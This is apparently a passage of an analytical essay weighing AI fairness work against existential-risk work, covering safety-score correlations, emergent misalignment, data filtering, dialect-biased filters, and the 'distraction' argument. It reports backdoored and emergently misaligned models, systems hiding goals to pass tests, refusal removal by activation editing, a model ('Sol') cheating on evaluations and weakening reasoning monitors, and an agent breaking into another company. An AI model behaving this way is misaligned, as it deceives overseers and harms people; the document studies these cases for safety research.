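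Tests of what a more capable system tends to do can miss redlining too. The bank counts how often its agent does something outside its permissions. If the bank had the same agent decide loans, refusing an applicant for any reason would be within those permissions, so the agent could refuse everyone in South for a year without adding to the count.

These examples show that a good score on one aim does not guarantee that the other is met. They do not show whether the two scores are correlated in practice.

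### Shared causes

The bank's customer could argue that a good result on loans is indirect evidence about the agent, because carelessness causes both biased loan models and uncontrolled agents. Yellow fingers are similar evidence about lung cancer. They don't cause it, and a person can have either without the other, but smoking causes both, so a doctor who notices yellow fingers has some reason to check the lungs.

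To see how much such evidence is worth, suppose there are 1,000 AI systems, half from careful developers and half from careless ones. Among the careful developers' systems, 80 percent pass a bias test and 5 percent would break out of a sandbox. Among the careless developers' systems, 40 percent pass and 20 percent would break out. Suppose also that within each group, systems that pass the test are just as likely to break out as systems that fail it.

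| | Systems | Would break out | Share |
|---|---|---|---|
| Passed the bias test | 600 | 60 | 10% |
| Failed the bias test | 400 | 65 | 16% |
| All systems | 1,000 | 125 | 12.5% |

A pass therefore lowers the estimated chance of a breakout from 12.5 percent to 10 percent. The customer's reasoning is sound, but the effect is small, even though careless developers in this example are four times as likely as careful ones to produce a system that breaks out. If she knew how careful the developer was, the bias score would not change her estimate.

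A shared cause can also make a good score on one go with a bad score on the other. More capable models may do better on some bias tests because their reading comprehension is more accurate, and may be more dangerous because they contain more knowledge. In that case, a good bias score would be a reason to worry slightly more about catastrophe.

### Scores that follow general ability

Ren, Basart and colleagues (2024), in *Safetywashing*, investigated how closely scores on safety tests follow a model's general ability. They collected the results of 26 chat models released by 2024 on 12 tests of knowledge and reasoning, including mathematics, medicine and common sense. They then used principal component analysis to combine the 12 results into one ability score, weighting the tests so that the score spread the models out as much as possible. This score captured about 71 percent of the variation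 in the results. A small Qwen model scored −7.56, and the much larger Mixtral 8x22B scored 4.85.

The researchers then ranked the models by ability and, separately, by their results on each safety test, where a higher result always meant safer. Spearman's correlation, which compares two rankings, is 100 percent if they are identical, −100 percent if one is the reverse of the other, and near zero if they are unrelated.

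Three of the bias tests had low correlations with ability: −37.3 percent for BBQ's ambiguous questions, 28.5 percent for CrowS-Pairs (which uses pairs of sentences to test for stereotypes), and 33.2 percent for Discrim-Eval. These results are hard to tell from zero, because with 26 unrelated models, chance would typically produce a correlation of about 20 percent in either direction. Eight of the models came from one Qwen series, so chance could produce even larger correlations here. There is little sign that models become either more or less fair just by becoming more capable.

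Scores on BBQ's informative questions, which contain the clue needed for the right answer, had a correlation of 76.8 percent with general ability. That is about as high as the correlations among the ability tests themselves, which averaged 67.5 percent. Ren and colleagues use "safetywashing" to mean presenting a gain in ability as progress on safety, a narrower meaning than Harding and Kirk-Giannini's. They criticise Google DeepMind for reporting results on the informative questions as a safety result, although BBQ included them mainly for comparison with the ambiguous ones.

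Ren and colleagues also used a multiple-choice test of knowledge that could help someone make weapons or attack computers, and they counted a model as safer if it knew less. The correlations between safety on this test and ability were −87.5 percent for biology, −81.1 percent for chemistry and −86.0 percent for cybersecurity, so more capable models tended to have more of this dangerous knowledge.

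None of these figures is a correlation between the two aims, because each compares a safety test with general ability. They do limit what the correlation between the aims could be. If a bias test has correlation a with ability, and the biology test has correlation b, the correlation between the two tests must lie between

a × b − √((1 − a²)(1 − b²)) and a × b + √((1 − a²)(1 − b²))

Provided every test covered the same models, we can calculate the following ranges.

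| Bias test | Correlation with ability | Possible correlation with the biology safety score |
|---|---|---|
| BBQ, ambiguous questions | −37.3% | −12% to 78% |
| CrowS-Pairs | 28.5% | −71% to 21% |
| Discrim-Eval | 33.2% | −75% to 17% |
| BBQ, informative questions | 76.8% | −98% to −36% |

For the first three tests, the range includes zero, so we can't tell whether fairer models tended to contain more dangerous knowledge or less. For BBQ's informative questions, the correlation must be negative. Among these models, those that did better on that part of the bias test generally contained more knowledge that could help someone make a bioweapon, so a good score was a reason for a customer to worry more about biological weapons.

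This result is limited because the ranking includes both tiny and large models, and the connection may not hold among models of similar ability. Dangerous knowledge is also different from a tendency to misuse it. Ren and colleagues included a test of power-seeking behaviour in text adventure games, and the safety score on that test had a correlation of −46.1 percent with ability. By the same calculation, the correlation between that safety score and the score on BBQ's informative questions could be anywhere from −92 to 21 percent, so it could be negative or positive. To learn more, researchers would have to run tests for both aims on the same current models and compare models of similar ability.

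### Narrow training with broad effects

The two scores would be more strongly connected if a single fault inside a model caused both kinds of harm. Experiments on emergent misalignment, in which training a model on a narrow task makes it behave badly in many unrelated situations, suggest that this can happen.

In *Emergent Misalignment* (2025), Jan Betley and colleagues fine-tuned OpenAI's GPT-4o on 6,000 coding examples in which the assistant wrote code with a security flaw and didn't warn the user. The training data did not discuss women, minorities or the future of humanity. The researchers then asked the model unrelated questions, such as what it thought about gender roles, which historical figures it would invite to dinner and what it would do as ruler of the world. On eight selected questions, about 20 percent of its answers were misaligned, while the original model gave none. Some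 of these answers demeaned women or named leading Nazis as dinner guests, and others said AI should enslave humans.

When the users in the training examples asked for insecure code for a computer security class, the resulting model did not become broadly misaligned, so the flawed code alone did not cause the original model's misalignment. One plausible explanation is that the original examples taught the model to behave like someone with bad intentions, and people with bad intentions in its training text tend to be bad in several ways.

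Later experiments support this explanation. In *Model Organisms for Emergent Misalignment* (2025), Edward Turner, Anna Soligo and colleagues produced the effect with bad medical advice, risky financial advice and dangerous tips on extreme sports. In *Persona Features Control Emergent Misalignment* (2025), Miles Wang and colleagues at OpenAI found a pattern of internal activity that they associated with toxic characters. Strengthening it made a model give misaligned answers, and weakening it made a misaligned model behave better.

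These results are the best evidence for the customer's side of the argument. If the bank's model started insulting women after an update, the bank would have good reason to check whether the model had also become hostile to its users or to people in general.

A good score on a bias test is less useful than a bad one as evidence about catastrophic risk. Betley and colleagues also trained a model to write insecure code only when a particular trigger appeared in the prompt. It gave misaligned answers when the trigger was present and looked normal otherwise, so a bias test without the trigger would have missed the problem. In many extinction scenarios, the AI system hides its goals until it can act on them, and such a system would have a strong reason to do well on a bias test.

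In *What Shapes Emergent Misalignment?*, Zhang, Weckauff and colleagues (2026) describe the misalignment as broad but uneven across questions. They could partly predict how well a narrowly trained model would do on a question from the internal activity that question produced before the narrow training. They also found that the training shifted the model's internal activity in similar ways on the training prompts and the test questions, which helps explain how a narrow fault can spread. But because the damage depends on the original model and on the question, a bias test might show little damage even if other behaviour is much worse.

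Most of the bias researchers find in lending does not look like emergent misalignment either. GPT-4 Turbo recommended fewer loans for Black applicants but showed no sign of hostility to humanity, and the postcode model had no attitudes. Researchers produced emergent misalignment by training models on harmful examples. They then mostly recorded the models' written answers to questions, and a model that writes that AI should enslave humans is still far from able to do it.

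Evidence about the tests carries over from one aim to the other more easily than evidence about the model's character. If the bank learns that its model often recognises when it is being tested as an agent, the bank should check whether the model also recognises the invented loan applications in a paired audit as a test.

### The Texas City refinery

The oil company BP mistakenly treated a good score for one kind of safety as evidence about another. Its refinery in Texas City, Texas, had a very low rate of personal injuries, which BP took as a sign that the refinery was safe. On 23 March 2005, an explosion there killed 15 people and injured 180.

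Safety engineers distinguish personal safety from process safety. Personal safety concerns accidents such as falls and vehicle collisions, which usually hurt one worker at a time. Process safety concerns leaks, fires and explosions, which are much rarer but can kill many people at once. The injury rate measures injuries relative to hours worked, and most of those injuries come from falls and other small accidents. BP's version of the rate counted a death the same as an injury.

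According to the U.S. Chemical Safety Board's *BP Texas City Final Investigation Report* (2007), the disaster began when workers restarting part of the refinery pumped flammable liquid into a tower for more than three hours without letting any out. A faulty gauge showed the level falling while the tower was overfilling. Liquid eventually shot out of a vent and formed a cloud of vapour, which a nearby truck's engine probably ignited. Everyone killed was working in or around temporary trailers, the closest of which was 37 metres from the vent equipment.

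In July 2004, managers had reported a "best ever" injury rate to a visiting senior executive. But hazardous material escaped from equipment 607 times that year, up 52 percent from 399 in 2002. A safety manager wrote in February 2005 that the refinery was on the verge of something bigger. According to the U.S. Chemical Safety Board, BP's executives had considered stepping in but did not, because the injury rates had improved. The government's workplace safety agency made a similar mistake by concentrating its inspections on sites with high injury rates.

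The BP U.S. Refineries Independent Safety Review Panel (2007) examined all five of BP's American refineries and reached the same conclusion. It found that personal safety had improved significantly, but that BP mistakenly took this as evidence about process safety, which gave the company "a false sense of confidence".

Texas City is a good test of the argument from shared causes, because the refinery had budget cuts, poor training and tired staff, which could all be expected to cause both falls and explosions. Yet personal safety improved while process safety got worse, apparently because managers worked hard on the one that BP rewarded. Bonuses depended partly on injury rates and, until 2003, also on how promptly the site dealt with known process safety problems. After BP dropped that second metric, the share of these problems dealt with on time fell from 95 percent in 2002 to 79 percent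 in 2004.

A similar thing could happen with AI developers. If careful companies tend to get good bias scores without trying to, the scores are some evidence of care. Once companies train models specifically to do well on BBQ, or pay staff for good results, a careless company can get a good score too. In the example with 1,000 systems, if careless developers raised their pass rate from 40 to 80 percent without changing anything else, the chance of a breakout would be 12.5 percent whether or not a system passed, so the bias score would no longer be evidence about breakouts.

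The investigators studied the Texas City refinery because it exploded, so their reports can't show how often injury rates mislead. Perhaps many refineries with few injuries are also well protected against explosions. The comparison also makes the AI problem look easier than it is. BP's count of leaks was a far better warning than the injury rate because engineers understood how a leak could lead to an explosion, and nobody understands existential catastrophe that well.

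## Whether a safeguard against one helps or harms the other

A safeguard changes how a system behaves or who can use it, so a safeguard against one harm can directly affect the other. The table sorts eight safeguards by their likely effects. Its last column is based on reasoning about how each safeguard works, because nobody can measure how much it lowers the probability of an existential catastrophe.

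| | Safeguard | Risk of group harm | Risk of existential catastrophe |
|---|---|---|---|
| Helps with one only | Removing dangerous biology texts from training data | Little change | Lower |
| | Correcting gaps in loan approvals | Lower | Little change |
| Helps with one, can worsen the other | Filtering harmful content | Can rise for speakers of some dialects | Lower |
| | Checking users' identity or nationality | Can rise | Lower |
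| | Surveillance to catch people planning mass murder | Can rise | Lower from misuse, perhaps higher from dystopia |
| Can help with both | Reading a model's internal workings | Lower | Lower |
| | Outside audits | Lower | Lower |
| | Incident reporting | Lower | Lower |

### Safeguards that help with only one

A developer can try to keep a model from learning about biological weapons by removing the relevant texts before training. In *Deep Ignorance*, O'Brien, Casper and colleagues (2025) compiled a list of terms from papers on dangerous biology and discarded every document that contained at least two of them, which removed 8.42 percent of the documents from the main stage of training. They then trained language models with 6.9 billion parameters, the internal numbers that training adjusts. The filtered models scored much lower than an unfiltered one on dangerous biology, but about the same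 on other school subjects and common sense.

Anyone who downloads a model can train it further, so the researchers tried to put the knowledge back by training the filtered models on about 300 million tokens of biology papers. The models resisted 10,000 steps of this training, over ten times more than models whose safeguards were added after the main training. But the attack took only about 17 hours on two advanced chips, so a well-funded group could train them for much longer. The filtered models could also answer dangerous questions when the prompt included a passage with the answer. The imaginary bank's agent could find such a passage online, although the person using it could too.

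In *Shaping capabilities with token-level data filtering*, Rathi and Radford (2026) removed individual tokens from training data instead of whole documents, using medicine as a harmless stand-in for dangerous knowledge. Their largest filtered model, with 1.8 billion parameters, predicted medical text only as well as an unfiltered model trained with one seven-thousandth of the computing power. With whole documents filtered, performance fell only to that of an unfiltered model trained with one-thirtieth of the computing power. In *DETER*, Glarou and Jaggi (2026) actively suppressed medical knowledge during training. An attacker then needed over 20 times as much medical text to restore it as after filtering alone.

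These models are small, and Bengio and colleagues warn that filtering very large datasets is expensive and prone to errors. Developers of AI models for biology also use the method. Evo 2's training data, for example, leaves out the genomes of viruses that infect humans, other animals and plants. According to *The Effectiveness and Durability of Pretraining Data Filtering in Protein Language Models* (2026), it is still unclear whether the results from text models apply to biological ones.

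None of these experiments tested loan decisions, but there is little reason to expect filtering to change them. A language model learns which names and cities go with which race from ordinary text, and filtering by a list of virology terms leaves nearly all of that text in place. A filter that removed too much could still do harm. Rathi and Radford's filtered model gave far worse answers to common health questions, and a deployed model with that fault would do more harm to people who can't afford a doctor than to others.

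Correcting the bank's approval gaps usually doesn't affect the agent either. If the bank stops using postcodes or adds "use no bias" to the loan prompt, the agent keeps the same tools, permissions and internet connection. But if the bank retrains the shared model on corrected loan decisions, it also changes the model that runs the agent. Training on corrected decisions is unlikely to make the agent dangerous, but the experiments on emergent misalignment are a good reason to test the agent again after any retraining.

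### Filters that penalise a dialect

Developers also filter hateful or otherwise harmful language from training data and from what people write to a model. These filters can wrongly flag African American English, a dialect that many Black Americans speak. *Harm Is Behavioural, Moderation Is Lexical* (2026) describes the best-known evidence, a 2019 study by Maarten Sap and colleagues. They found that features of the dialect were correlated with "toxic" labels in widely used datasets, and that models trained on those datasets were up to twice as likely to label tweets by African Americans offensive. Human labellers were less likely to call a tweet offensive when told its likely dialect, so part of the problem came from the labels. That same year, Davidson, Bhattacharya and Weber trained classifiers on five sets of tweets and found racial bias in all five.

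Newer studies find similar problems at several stages of building a language model. *Dialect vs Demographics* (2026) reports that harmful-content detectors disproportionately flag text resembling the dialect, and that quality and toxicity filters remove a disproportionate share of it from training data. The dialect makes up only 0.007 to 0.18 percent of the documents in major datasets. Reward models, which developers use to teach a language model what people prefer, are on average 4 percent less accurate on this kind of text.

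Small differences add up over a conversation. Suppose the bank's customer chat wrongly blocks 5 percent of harmless messages in standard English and 10 percent in African American English. If the errors are independent, the chance that at least one of a customer's ten messages gets blocked is

1 − 0.95¹⁰ = 40 percent in standard English

1 − 0.90¹⁰ = 65 percent in African American English.

Most of this evidence concerns abuse filters, which developers install largely to protect groups, so it often shows a safeguard against one group harm causing another. A filter for instructions on making viruses looks for technical vocabulary, so it should be less likely to react to dialect. The risk of wrongly flagging dialect is greater if a company uses one classifier for everything from insults to weapons, or flags more text because it fears the worst case. Rathi and Radford found that even a poor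 classifier can remove dangerous knowledge if developers set it to flag more text, but it then removes more harmless text too. Developers can check which groups these mistakes affect by comparing how often harmless text in each dialect is flagged, as they would compare loan approval rates between groups.

A safeguard can also hide prejudice. *Dialect vs Demographics* describes work by Valentin Hofmann and colleagues, who found that models produced fairly positive statements about African Americans when the prompt named their race but negative judgments when only their dialect suggested it. This contrast was especially strong in newer models trained on human feedback, which developers also use to teach models to refuse dangerous requests.

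### Checking users and watching everyone

Some dangerous knowledge is too useful to delete, so a developer may prefer to control who can use it. The developer could require a passport from anyone who wants to use its most capable model. This would deter some criminals and help investigators trace others. But according to the World Bank, around 800 million people have no official proof of identity, and in poor countries women are less likely than men to have it.

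Checks on nationality can also harm people who are entitled to access. American export controls restrict which foreigners may see certain technology. The Justice Department accused General Motors of demanding unnecessary foreign passports from permanent residents because it combined its export checks with its checks on new employees' right to work. The company agreed in 2023 to pay $365,000. AI developers could make the same mistake, and a hostile government could still recruit someone with an acceptable passport. A developer can apply the last step of HUD's test for lending and ask whether another check would work as well and exclude fewer people. For a biology model, it might verify the user's laboratory and purpose instead of nationality.

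Surveillance is the most extreme proposal. In *The Vulnerable World Hypothesis* (2019), Nick Bostrom considers what could protect civilisation if a future technology let small groups kill millions. In one of his scenarios, everyone wears a tag with cameras and microphones, and computers and officials check the recordings for signs of an attack. He presents this as a possibility to weigh and acknowledges that it could help a tyrant.

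Even an accurate system would flag many innocent people. If 30 people in a country of 300 million were planning mass murder, a system that wrongly flagged 1 percent of everyone else would flag three million innocent people. If it wrongly flagged speakers of one dialect or followers of one religion twice as often as others, that group would face a disproportionate share of the searches and arrests. Officials may also choose their targets by group. After the attacks of 11 September 2001, the New York Police Department mapped and monitored Muslim neighbourhoods, and a senior officer testified in 2012 that the unit responsible had produced no leads in the previous six years.

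Surveillance could even increase the risk of existential catastrophe. A system that stops terrorists could also stop every attempt to remove a dictator, making a dystopia permanent. This risk counts against using surveillance to prevent extinction.

### Safeguards that can help with both

The strongest argument for reading a model's internal workings is that researchers have used similar methods on both kinds of problem. Karvonen and Marks reduced racial gaps in hiring decisions by adjusting a model's internal activity, and OpenAI researchers weakened a pattern of activity associated with emergent misalignment. Both results come from experiments, and neither shows that such methods would detect a capable system that hides its goals.

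Attackers can use the same methods, so understanding a model lowers risk only if the people who use that understanding want to lower it. In *Refusal in Language Models Is Mediated by a Single Direction* (2024), Andy Arditi and colleagues erased one direction from the internal activity of 13 downloadable chat models, and the models then largely stopped refusing harmful requests.

Outside audits have a longer record with group harm. In *Actionable Auditing* (2019), Inioluwa Deborah Raji and Joy Buolamwini retested face-analysis software from three companies that an earlier audit had criticised. All three released new versions within seven months, and their error rates for darker-skinned women fell by 17.7 to 30.4 percentage points. Amazon and Kairos, which the earlier audit had not covered, had error rates of 31 and 22.5 percent for those women. Publicity probably explains part of this difference,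 though five companies are too few to be sure.

Outside audits for catastrophic risk have found useful information. METR, for example, found that Sol's cheating made its time horizon impossible to estimate reliably. But nobody can show that such an audit has prevented a catastrophe. An audit also helps only with the harm it looks for, so an auditor who tests the bank's agent for cyberattacks will learn nothing about its mortgage decisions.

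Incident reporting works best when somebody notices that something has gone wrong. The EU's AI Act defines a serious incident broadly enough to include deaths, disruption of critical infrastructure and breaches of laws that protect fundamental rights, so one reporting system could receive cases relevant to both aims. When an agent breaks into another company, the break-in can be reported as an incident, and OpenAI turned the attack on Hugging Face into a new test. But a woman turned down by a biased model usually sees only her own result, and discrimination often becomes visible only when someone compares thousands of decisions, as regulators do with mortgage data. An incident system for AI would need similar data to help much with redlining.

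### Whether today's fixes will carry over

Critch and Krueger argued in 2020 that a solution to a present safety problem, such as a self-driving car endangering pedestrians, could also help with far more powerful AI if it still works there. If it does not, people may keep trusting it and be less safe than if they had known they had no solution. Critch and Krueger therefore consider finding out which methods will generalise an important research problem.

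Monitors that read a model's written reasoning are a current example. They were useful with Sol, which cheated openly, but OpenAI finds Astra's reasoning less informative. A company that trusted the monitor as much as before would have the false sense of security that Critch and Krueger describe. Fairness methods can fail in a similar way. *Fairness in AI and Its Long-Term Implications on Society* (Bohdal, Hospedales and colleagues, 2023) reports that most of them stop working when the data change, for example when a medical model trained at prestigious hospitals is used at ordinary ones.

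Critch and Krueger argue that ethical problems with AI could become existential ones, and they compare AI with human institutions, which can endanger the public if nobody governs them ethically. An unaccountable loan model can harm its applicants, but a similarly unaccountable system in charge of an army could keep a ruling caste in power for ever. Even if Critch and Krueger are right, correcting a loan model today would not necessarily make that outcome less likely.

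### Critch's scores for research areas

In *Some AI research areas and their relevance to existential safety*, Critch (2020) scored ten fields by how much new work in them would help prevent an existential catastrophe. He calls the scores entirely subjective. He scored some research that sounds useful lower because companies may use the results for other purposes. The table shows eight of the ten fields.

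| Research area | Its aim | Score out of 10 |
|---|---|---|
| Accountability | Making developers answerable for their systems | 8 |
| Interpretability | Making a model's reasoning understandable | 8 |
| Computational social choice | Combining many people's preferences into a group decision | 7 |
| Fairness | Preventing unfair decisions | 6 |
| Side-effect minimisation | Completing a task without causing other damage | 4 |
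| Multi-agent learning | Training several AI systems that interact | 2 |
| Preference learning | Teaching a system what people want | 1 |
| Robustness to unfamiliar data | Keeping a system reliable when conditions change | 1 |

The high score for fairness relies mainly on what Critch calls governance demands, social and political pressure on companies to make AI have some effects and avoid others. A company can dismiss a demand as impossible if a solution is ten years away, but less easily once researchers have published one. Fairness research therefore gets governments used to making demands of AI companies, and Critch hopes they will later demand protection from extinction too. He adds that fairness research makes engineers think about society as a whole and may work against concentrations of power, since it is unfair to endanger all of humanity without consulting everyone.

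Koen Holtman, who used to work for a medical equipment company, replied that many such demands need no new research. Makers of medical devices have to document their development and testing, and regulators can keep a product off the market if they find the process inadequate. Governments could require the same of AI companies. Recent American lending law supports his point, since the CFPB dropped its effects test in 2026 even though lenders have known how to calculate approval gaps for decades. A technical solution can make a demand easier to defend, but people with power can still reject it.

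Daniel Filan, an AI safety researcher, objected that Critch seemed to treat demands for governance as generally good. Established companies can capture a regulator and have it write rules that mainly keep out competitors. Critch answered that he values the demand for fairness in particular, partly because people fight less when things are fairer, and agreed that researchers should support only legitimate demands.

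Critch gave robustness a low score because he expects it mainly to speed up the release of powerful systems. He assumes that a company releases a product once it reaches a fixed reliability score, say 80 out of 100. Better research then gets the product to 80 sooner but doesn't make it any safer on the day of its release. Paul Christiano replied that companies weigh several qualities at once. Suppose a company releases a product when its scores for reliability and speed add up to 150. If research makes reliability easier to achieve, the company might release a product that scores 90 for reliability and 60 for speed instead of 80 and 70, which would be safer for the public.

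Astra had fewer faults than Sol in most of OpenAI's tests. This fits Christiano's account better, since the reliability of released models has not stayed fixed. But Astra is also more capable, so it may need to be more reliable than Sol to be equally safe. Critch could still be right that the improvement let OpenAI release Astra earlier.

Rohin Shah, another AI safety researcher, used Critch's own reasoning to defend the low-scoring areas. If a government demands that a system be fair, engineers have to train it to behave fairly, which takes something close to preference learning, and then make sure it still does so in unfamiliar conditions, which takes robustness. Bohdal and colleagues' finding about fairness methods that fail on new data supports his argument. If fairness in real use depends on robustness, it is hard to see how fairness could deserve six points and robustness only one.

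Critch and Christiano disagree most about what remains dangerous once each AI system does what its owner wants. Critch expects much of the danger to come from many such systems competing in ways nobody can follow, so he wants systems that are visibly fair and beneficial to society as well as obedient. Christiano thinks firms and governments could use obedient systems to manage many of these problems. He also asks why a group that used AI to seize power would adopt a fairer technique just because researchers had invented one. His objection is a serious problem for anyone who hopes fairness research will prevent permanent caste rule.

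### Whether unfair AI could cause social collapse

Bohdal and colleagues make a more direct argument, that unfair AI could contribute to the collapse of society without becoming much more powerful. If they are right, correcting approval gaps belongs in the last group of the table, because it would also lower the risk of catastrophe.

Their argument starts with a feedback loop. A biased model harms a group, the results enter the data for the next model, and that model is more biased still. For example, a court system might give members of one group longer sentences, which make it harder for them to find work afterwards and so more likely that they reoffend. Bohdal and colleagues compare the process to compound interest. If each round multiplies a gap by β, then after t rounds

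gap = original gap × βᵗ

The 8.5-point gap in the mortgage experiment would grow to 22 points after ten rounds if β were 1.1, and shrink to 3 points if β were 0.9. Bohdal and colleagues cite studies in which models amplified bias, but they do not show that β stays above 1 from one generation to the next. β cannot stay above 1 forever, because the gap cannot exceed 100 points, and at 1.1 it would do so in the 26th round.

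The bank's postcode model already approves everyone in North and refuses everyone in South, so a second model trained on its decisions would do the same. The racial gap would stay at 71 points, which is bad for the people in South but would not by itself lead to collapse.

The next step is that institutions keep using biased systems because they lack staff or because replacing the systems is expensive. This is plausible, since organisations often discover a bias only years after they start using a system. Lawsuits, journalists and competitors can still force changes, though they would have less effect if most institutions relied on the same few models.

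Bohdal and colleagues then expect the people who suffer to protest, and perhaps turn to violence when other pressures such as climate change add to their anger. American history partly supports this expectation. After riots in many cities in 1967, a presidential commission listed inadequate housing among the main grievances of Black residents. But the United States did not collapse, and many societies have oppressed minorities for generations without a civil war. The paper's main example of combined pressures is Syria, where it links drought to the 2011 uprising. Jan Selby and colleagues, in *Climate Change and the Syrian Civil War Revisited* (2017), found no solid evidence that migration caused by the drought helped start the war.

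Finally, unrest would have to turn into civil wars in many countries at once and endanger civilisation. Bohdal and colleagues say only that this could happen. Like Kasirzadeh's accumulative hypothesis, their argument does not explain why humanity could never recover. It gives some reason to expect unfair AI to cause unrest, but very little to expect an existential catastrophe. Bohdal and colleagues believe that people can avoid the severe risks with care and more research.

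### Whether preventing small failures makes a later one worse

Cappelen, Dever and Hawthorne (2024), in *AI Safety*, argue that safeguards against AI disasters may be dangerous. They imagine a climber who is certain to fall. Four feet up, she asks for chalk to improve her grip. The chalk would only let her climb higher before she falls, so it would be kinder to refuse and let her break a few bones now.

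Their argument about AI has four premises:

- A safety failure will certainly happen. They suggest counting an event directly responsible for at least 10,000 deaths.
- The more powerful AI is when it first fails, the worse we should expect the outcome to be.
- Safeguards raise the level of power we should expect AI to have at its first failure.
- We should not do something if we expect it to make things worse.

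Together these claims imply that we should not make AI safer. Cappelen and colleagues present this conclusion as a puzzle, and they exempt ordinary precautions such as sterilising surgical instruments, which doesn't make the instruments more dangerous later.

It is doubtful that failure is certain, because the annual chance of failure could fall over time. If it started at 10 percent and halved every year, the chance of a failure ever happening would be only about 19 percent. Cappelen and colleagues reply that safety depends on fallible people and has to become nearly perfect, while causing damage takes no precision. They also expect occasional periods when AI's power to do harm gets ahead of its power to prevent it. These are good reasons to think safety will be difficult, but they don't make failure certain.

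The second premise is more plausible, at least on average, because a system that controls more can usually damage more. The third premise holds for a safeguard that delays failure while AI keeps improving. It also resembles Critch's worry about robustness, since systems that seem safe attract money and customers. A safeguard that limits what a system can do, such as a sandbox or a filter on dangerous biology, may instead keep the system less powerful.

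A bigger problem is that the argument compares only first failures. Suppose AI gains one unit of power a year and a failure does damage equal to the AI's power at the time. The chance of failure each year is 50 percent without safeguards and 10 percent with them.

| | Without safeguards | With safeguards |
|---|---|---|
| Expected time to the first failure | 2 years | 10 years |
| Expected damage from the first failure | 2 | 10 |
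| Expected number of failures in ten years | 5 | 1 |
| Expected total damage in ten years | 27.5 | 5.5 |

Safeguards make the first failure five times worse but reduce the total damage over the decade by a factor of five. The last two rows assume that development continues after a failure. If the first failure always ended development for good, only the first two rows would matter, and Cappelen and colleagues would be right to prefer an early failure.

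They consider a similar reply, that people might learn from a failure, and answer that a climber who is right to refuse chalk on one climb is right to refuse it on every climb. But a climber starts each climb from the ground, while AI developers keep the knowledge and models they had before the failure. The attack on Hugging Face killed nobody, so it falls far below their threshold, but it was the kind of small failure that might have halted development, and OpenAI still went on to release Astra.

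Cappelen and colleagues' argument is strongest against safeguards whose main effect is to persuade people that a dangerous system is ready to use. Correcting the postcode model doesn't have that effect, because a fairer list of postcodes can't become powerful. Removing bias from a general language model might encourage banks to buy it and so help pay for its successor. But bias is only one of many things a buyer considers, and the families wrongly refused because of it are certainly being harmed now.

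## Whether attention to one takes from the other

The imaginary bank has one team of engineers, and an hour they spend attacking the agent's sandbox is an hour they don't spend comparing loan approvals. Many critics believe society faces the same choice, and that talk of extinction uses up attention and money that could help people whom AI already harms. This complaint, known as the distraction argument, has four premises:

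1. Attention and money for preventing harm from AI are limited.
2. Talk of extinction attracts a good deal of both.
3. Present harms, such as biased lending, therefore get less.
4. This is a mistake, because present harms are certain and extinction is speculative.

In a 2024 interview, the researcher Melanie Mitchell said that concentrating on existential threats "takes the focus away from things that are really important right now" (quoted in Swoboda, Uuk and colleagues, *Examining Popular Arguments Against AI Existential Risk*, 2025). In June 2023 the journal *Nature* published an editorial titled "Stop talking about tomorrow's AI doomsday when AI poses risks today", and *Big bang, low bar* is a reply to it. Loi, Müller and Spielkamp wrote in *Focus Attention on Accountability for AI* (2025), for the campaign group AlgorithmWatch, that calculating the odds of speculative disasters "redirects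 attention and resources away from AI's concrete harms today". They take long-term risks seriously but object to making hypothetical superhuman systems the sole focus.

Someone who thinks extinction is likely can make the reverse complaint, that work on bias uses up engineers, money and political goodwill that humanity needs to survive. Gyevnár and Kasirzadeh (2026), in *Bridging the Gap in the Responsible AI Divides*, mention people who dismiss research on AI ethics as "non-technical" and irrelevant to humanity's long-term future. Krueger makes a milder version of the complaint, that early work on bias made it easier for politicians to dismiss fears of extinction.

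The two aims seemed to compete in 2024, when California's governor, Gavin Newsom, vetoed a bill about catastrophic risks from the largest AI models. According to Swoboda and colleagues, he argued that it overlooked smaller, specialised models that could be just as disruptive. Concern for other harms was not his only reason, as he also feared that the bill would burden the state's AI companies. A year later he signed SB 53, which also deals with catastrophic risk.

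### Whether attention is a fixed sum

The first premise is true of any single budget. But the argument also depends on attention to one AI harm reducing attention to another. A person who reads an article about extinction might otherwise have read about football, and might go on to read about biased lending.

Research on both subjects has grown quickly. Roytburg and Miller (2026), in *Mind the Gap! Pathways Towards Unifying AI Safety and Ethics Research*, counted papers on AI safety or AI ethics at twelve large conferences. The total rose from 510 in 2020 to 1,871 in 2024, so both fields could expand.

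Swoboda and colleagues examine four ways talk of extinction might take attention from present harms. It might attract investment to AI, let technology executives dominate debates about policy, help companies steer discussion towards the future, or lead politicians to write laws about systems that don't exist yet. They find little evidence that it has done any of these. ChatGPT is a simpler explanation for the rise in investment, and executives were powerful before anyone discussed extinction. Companies also respond to present harms that threaten their reputations. Google, for example, took its Gemini image generator offline in February 2024 after it produced biased and historically inaccurate pictures.

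Politicians have addressed both kinds of harm. President Biden's executive order on AI, issued in October 2023 after months of public warnings about extinction, covered bias, fraud and job losses as well as the most powerful models. President Trump revoked the whole order in January 2025, ending its measures against both. The British government's international AI summit in November 2023 better fits the argument that attention to existential risk distracts from harm to specific groups, since three of its four round tables on risk dealt with subjects related to existential catastrophe. Swoboda and colleagues reply that an international meeting naturally concentrates on global problems.

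These examples show that politicians and companies did not ignore present harms, but not what would have happened if nobody had warned about extinction. If interest in bias rose by 50 percent after ChatGPT came out, it might have risen by 80 percent without competition from those warnings. Swoboda and colleagues accept that there may be some trade-offs. For instance, a developer worried about bias might spend time cleaning training data, which might do nothing against a system that pursues the wrong goals. Risto Uuk, a co-author of the paper, works at the Future of Life Institute, whose 2023 letter provoked much of the original complaint.

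The second premise is also open to doubt. *From Catastrophic to Concrete* (Trippenbach, Scala and colleagues, 2025) argues that campaigns about extinction have not produced sustained public action, partly because people avoid thinking about death. The researchers find that concern rises more with messages about jobs, relationships or mental health, which they tested on 1,063 people. Most of them work for campaign groups, which want to know what moves the public. Politicians and wealthy donors may react differently, and a few of them can redirect a lot of money.

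### Three experiments with headlines

Hoes and Gilardi (2025) tested the third premise on the public in *Existential risk narratives about AI do not distract from its immediate harms*. They ran three online experiments between February and June 2024, with 10,800 participants in total. The first had 3,000 Americans, the second 1,500 Americans and 1,500 Britons, and the third 4,800 Americans.

In each experiment, some participants read five headlines with short opening texts about existential risks from AI. Others read about its immediate harms or its benefits, and a control group read nothing. Hoes and Gilardi had ChatGPT rewrite real headlines in the style of the *New York Times* so that the groups' headlines would differ in topic but not in tone. Participants then rated how capable AI was of causing various outcomes, how likely these were within ten years, or how large their impact would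 be.

The headlines about existential risk raised people's ratings of AI's ability to cause an existential catastrophe by 0.28 points on a five-point scale in the first experiment and by 0.25 in the third. If the distraction argument is right, the same headlines should lower people's ratings of immediate harms.

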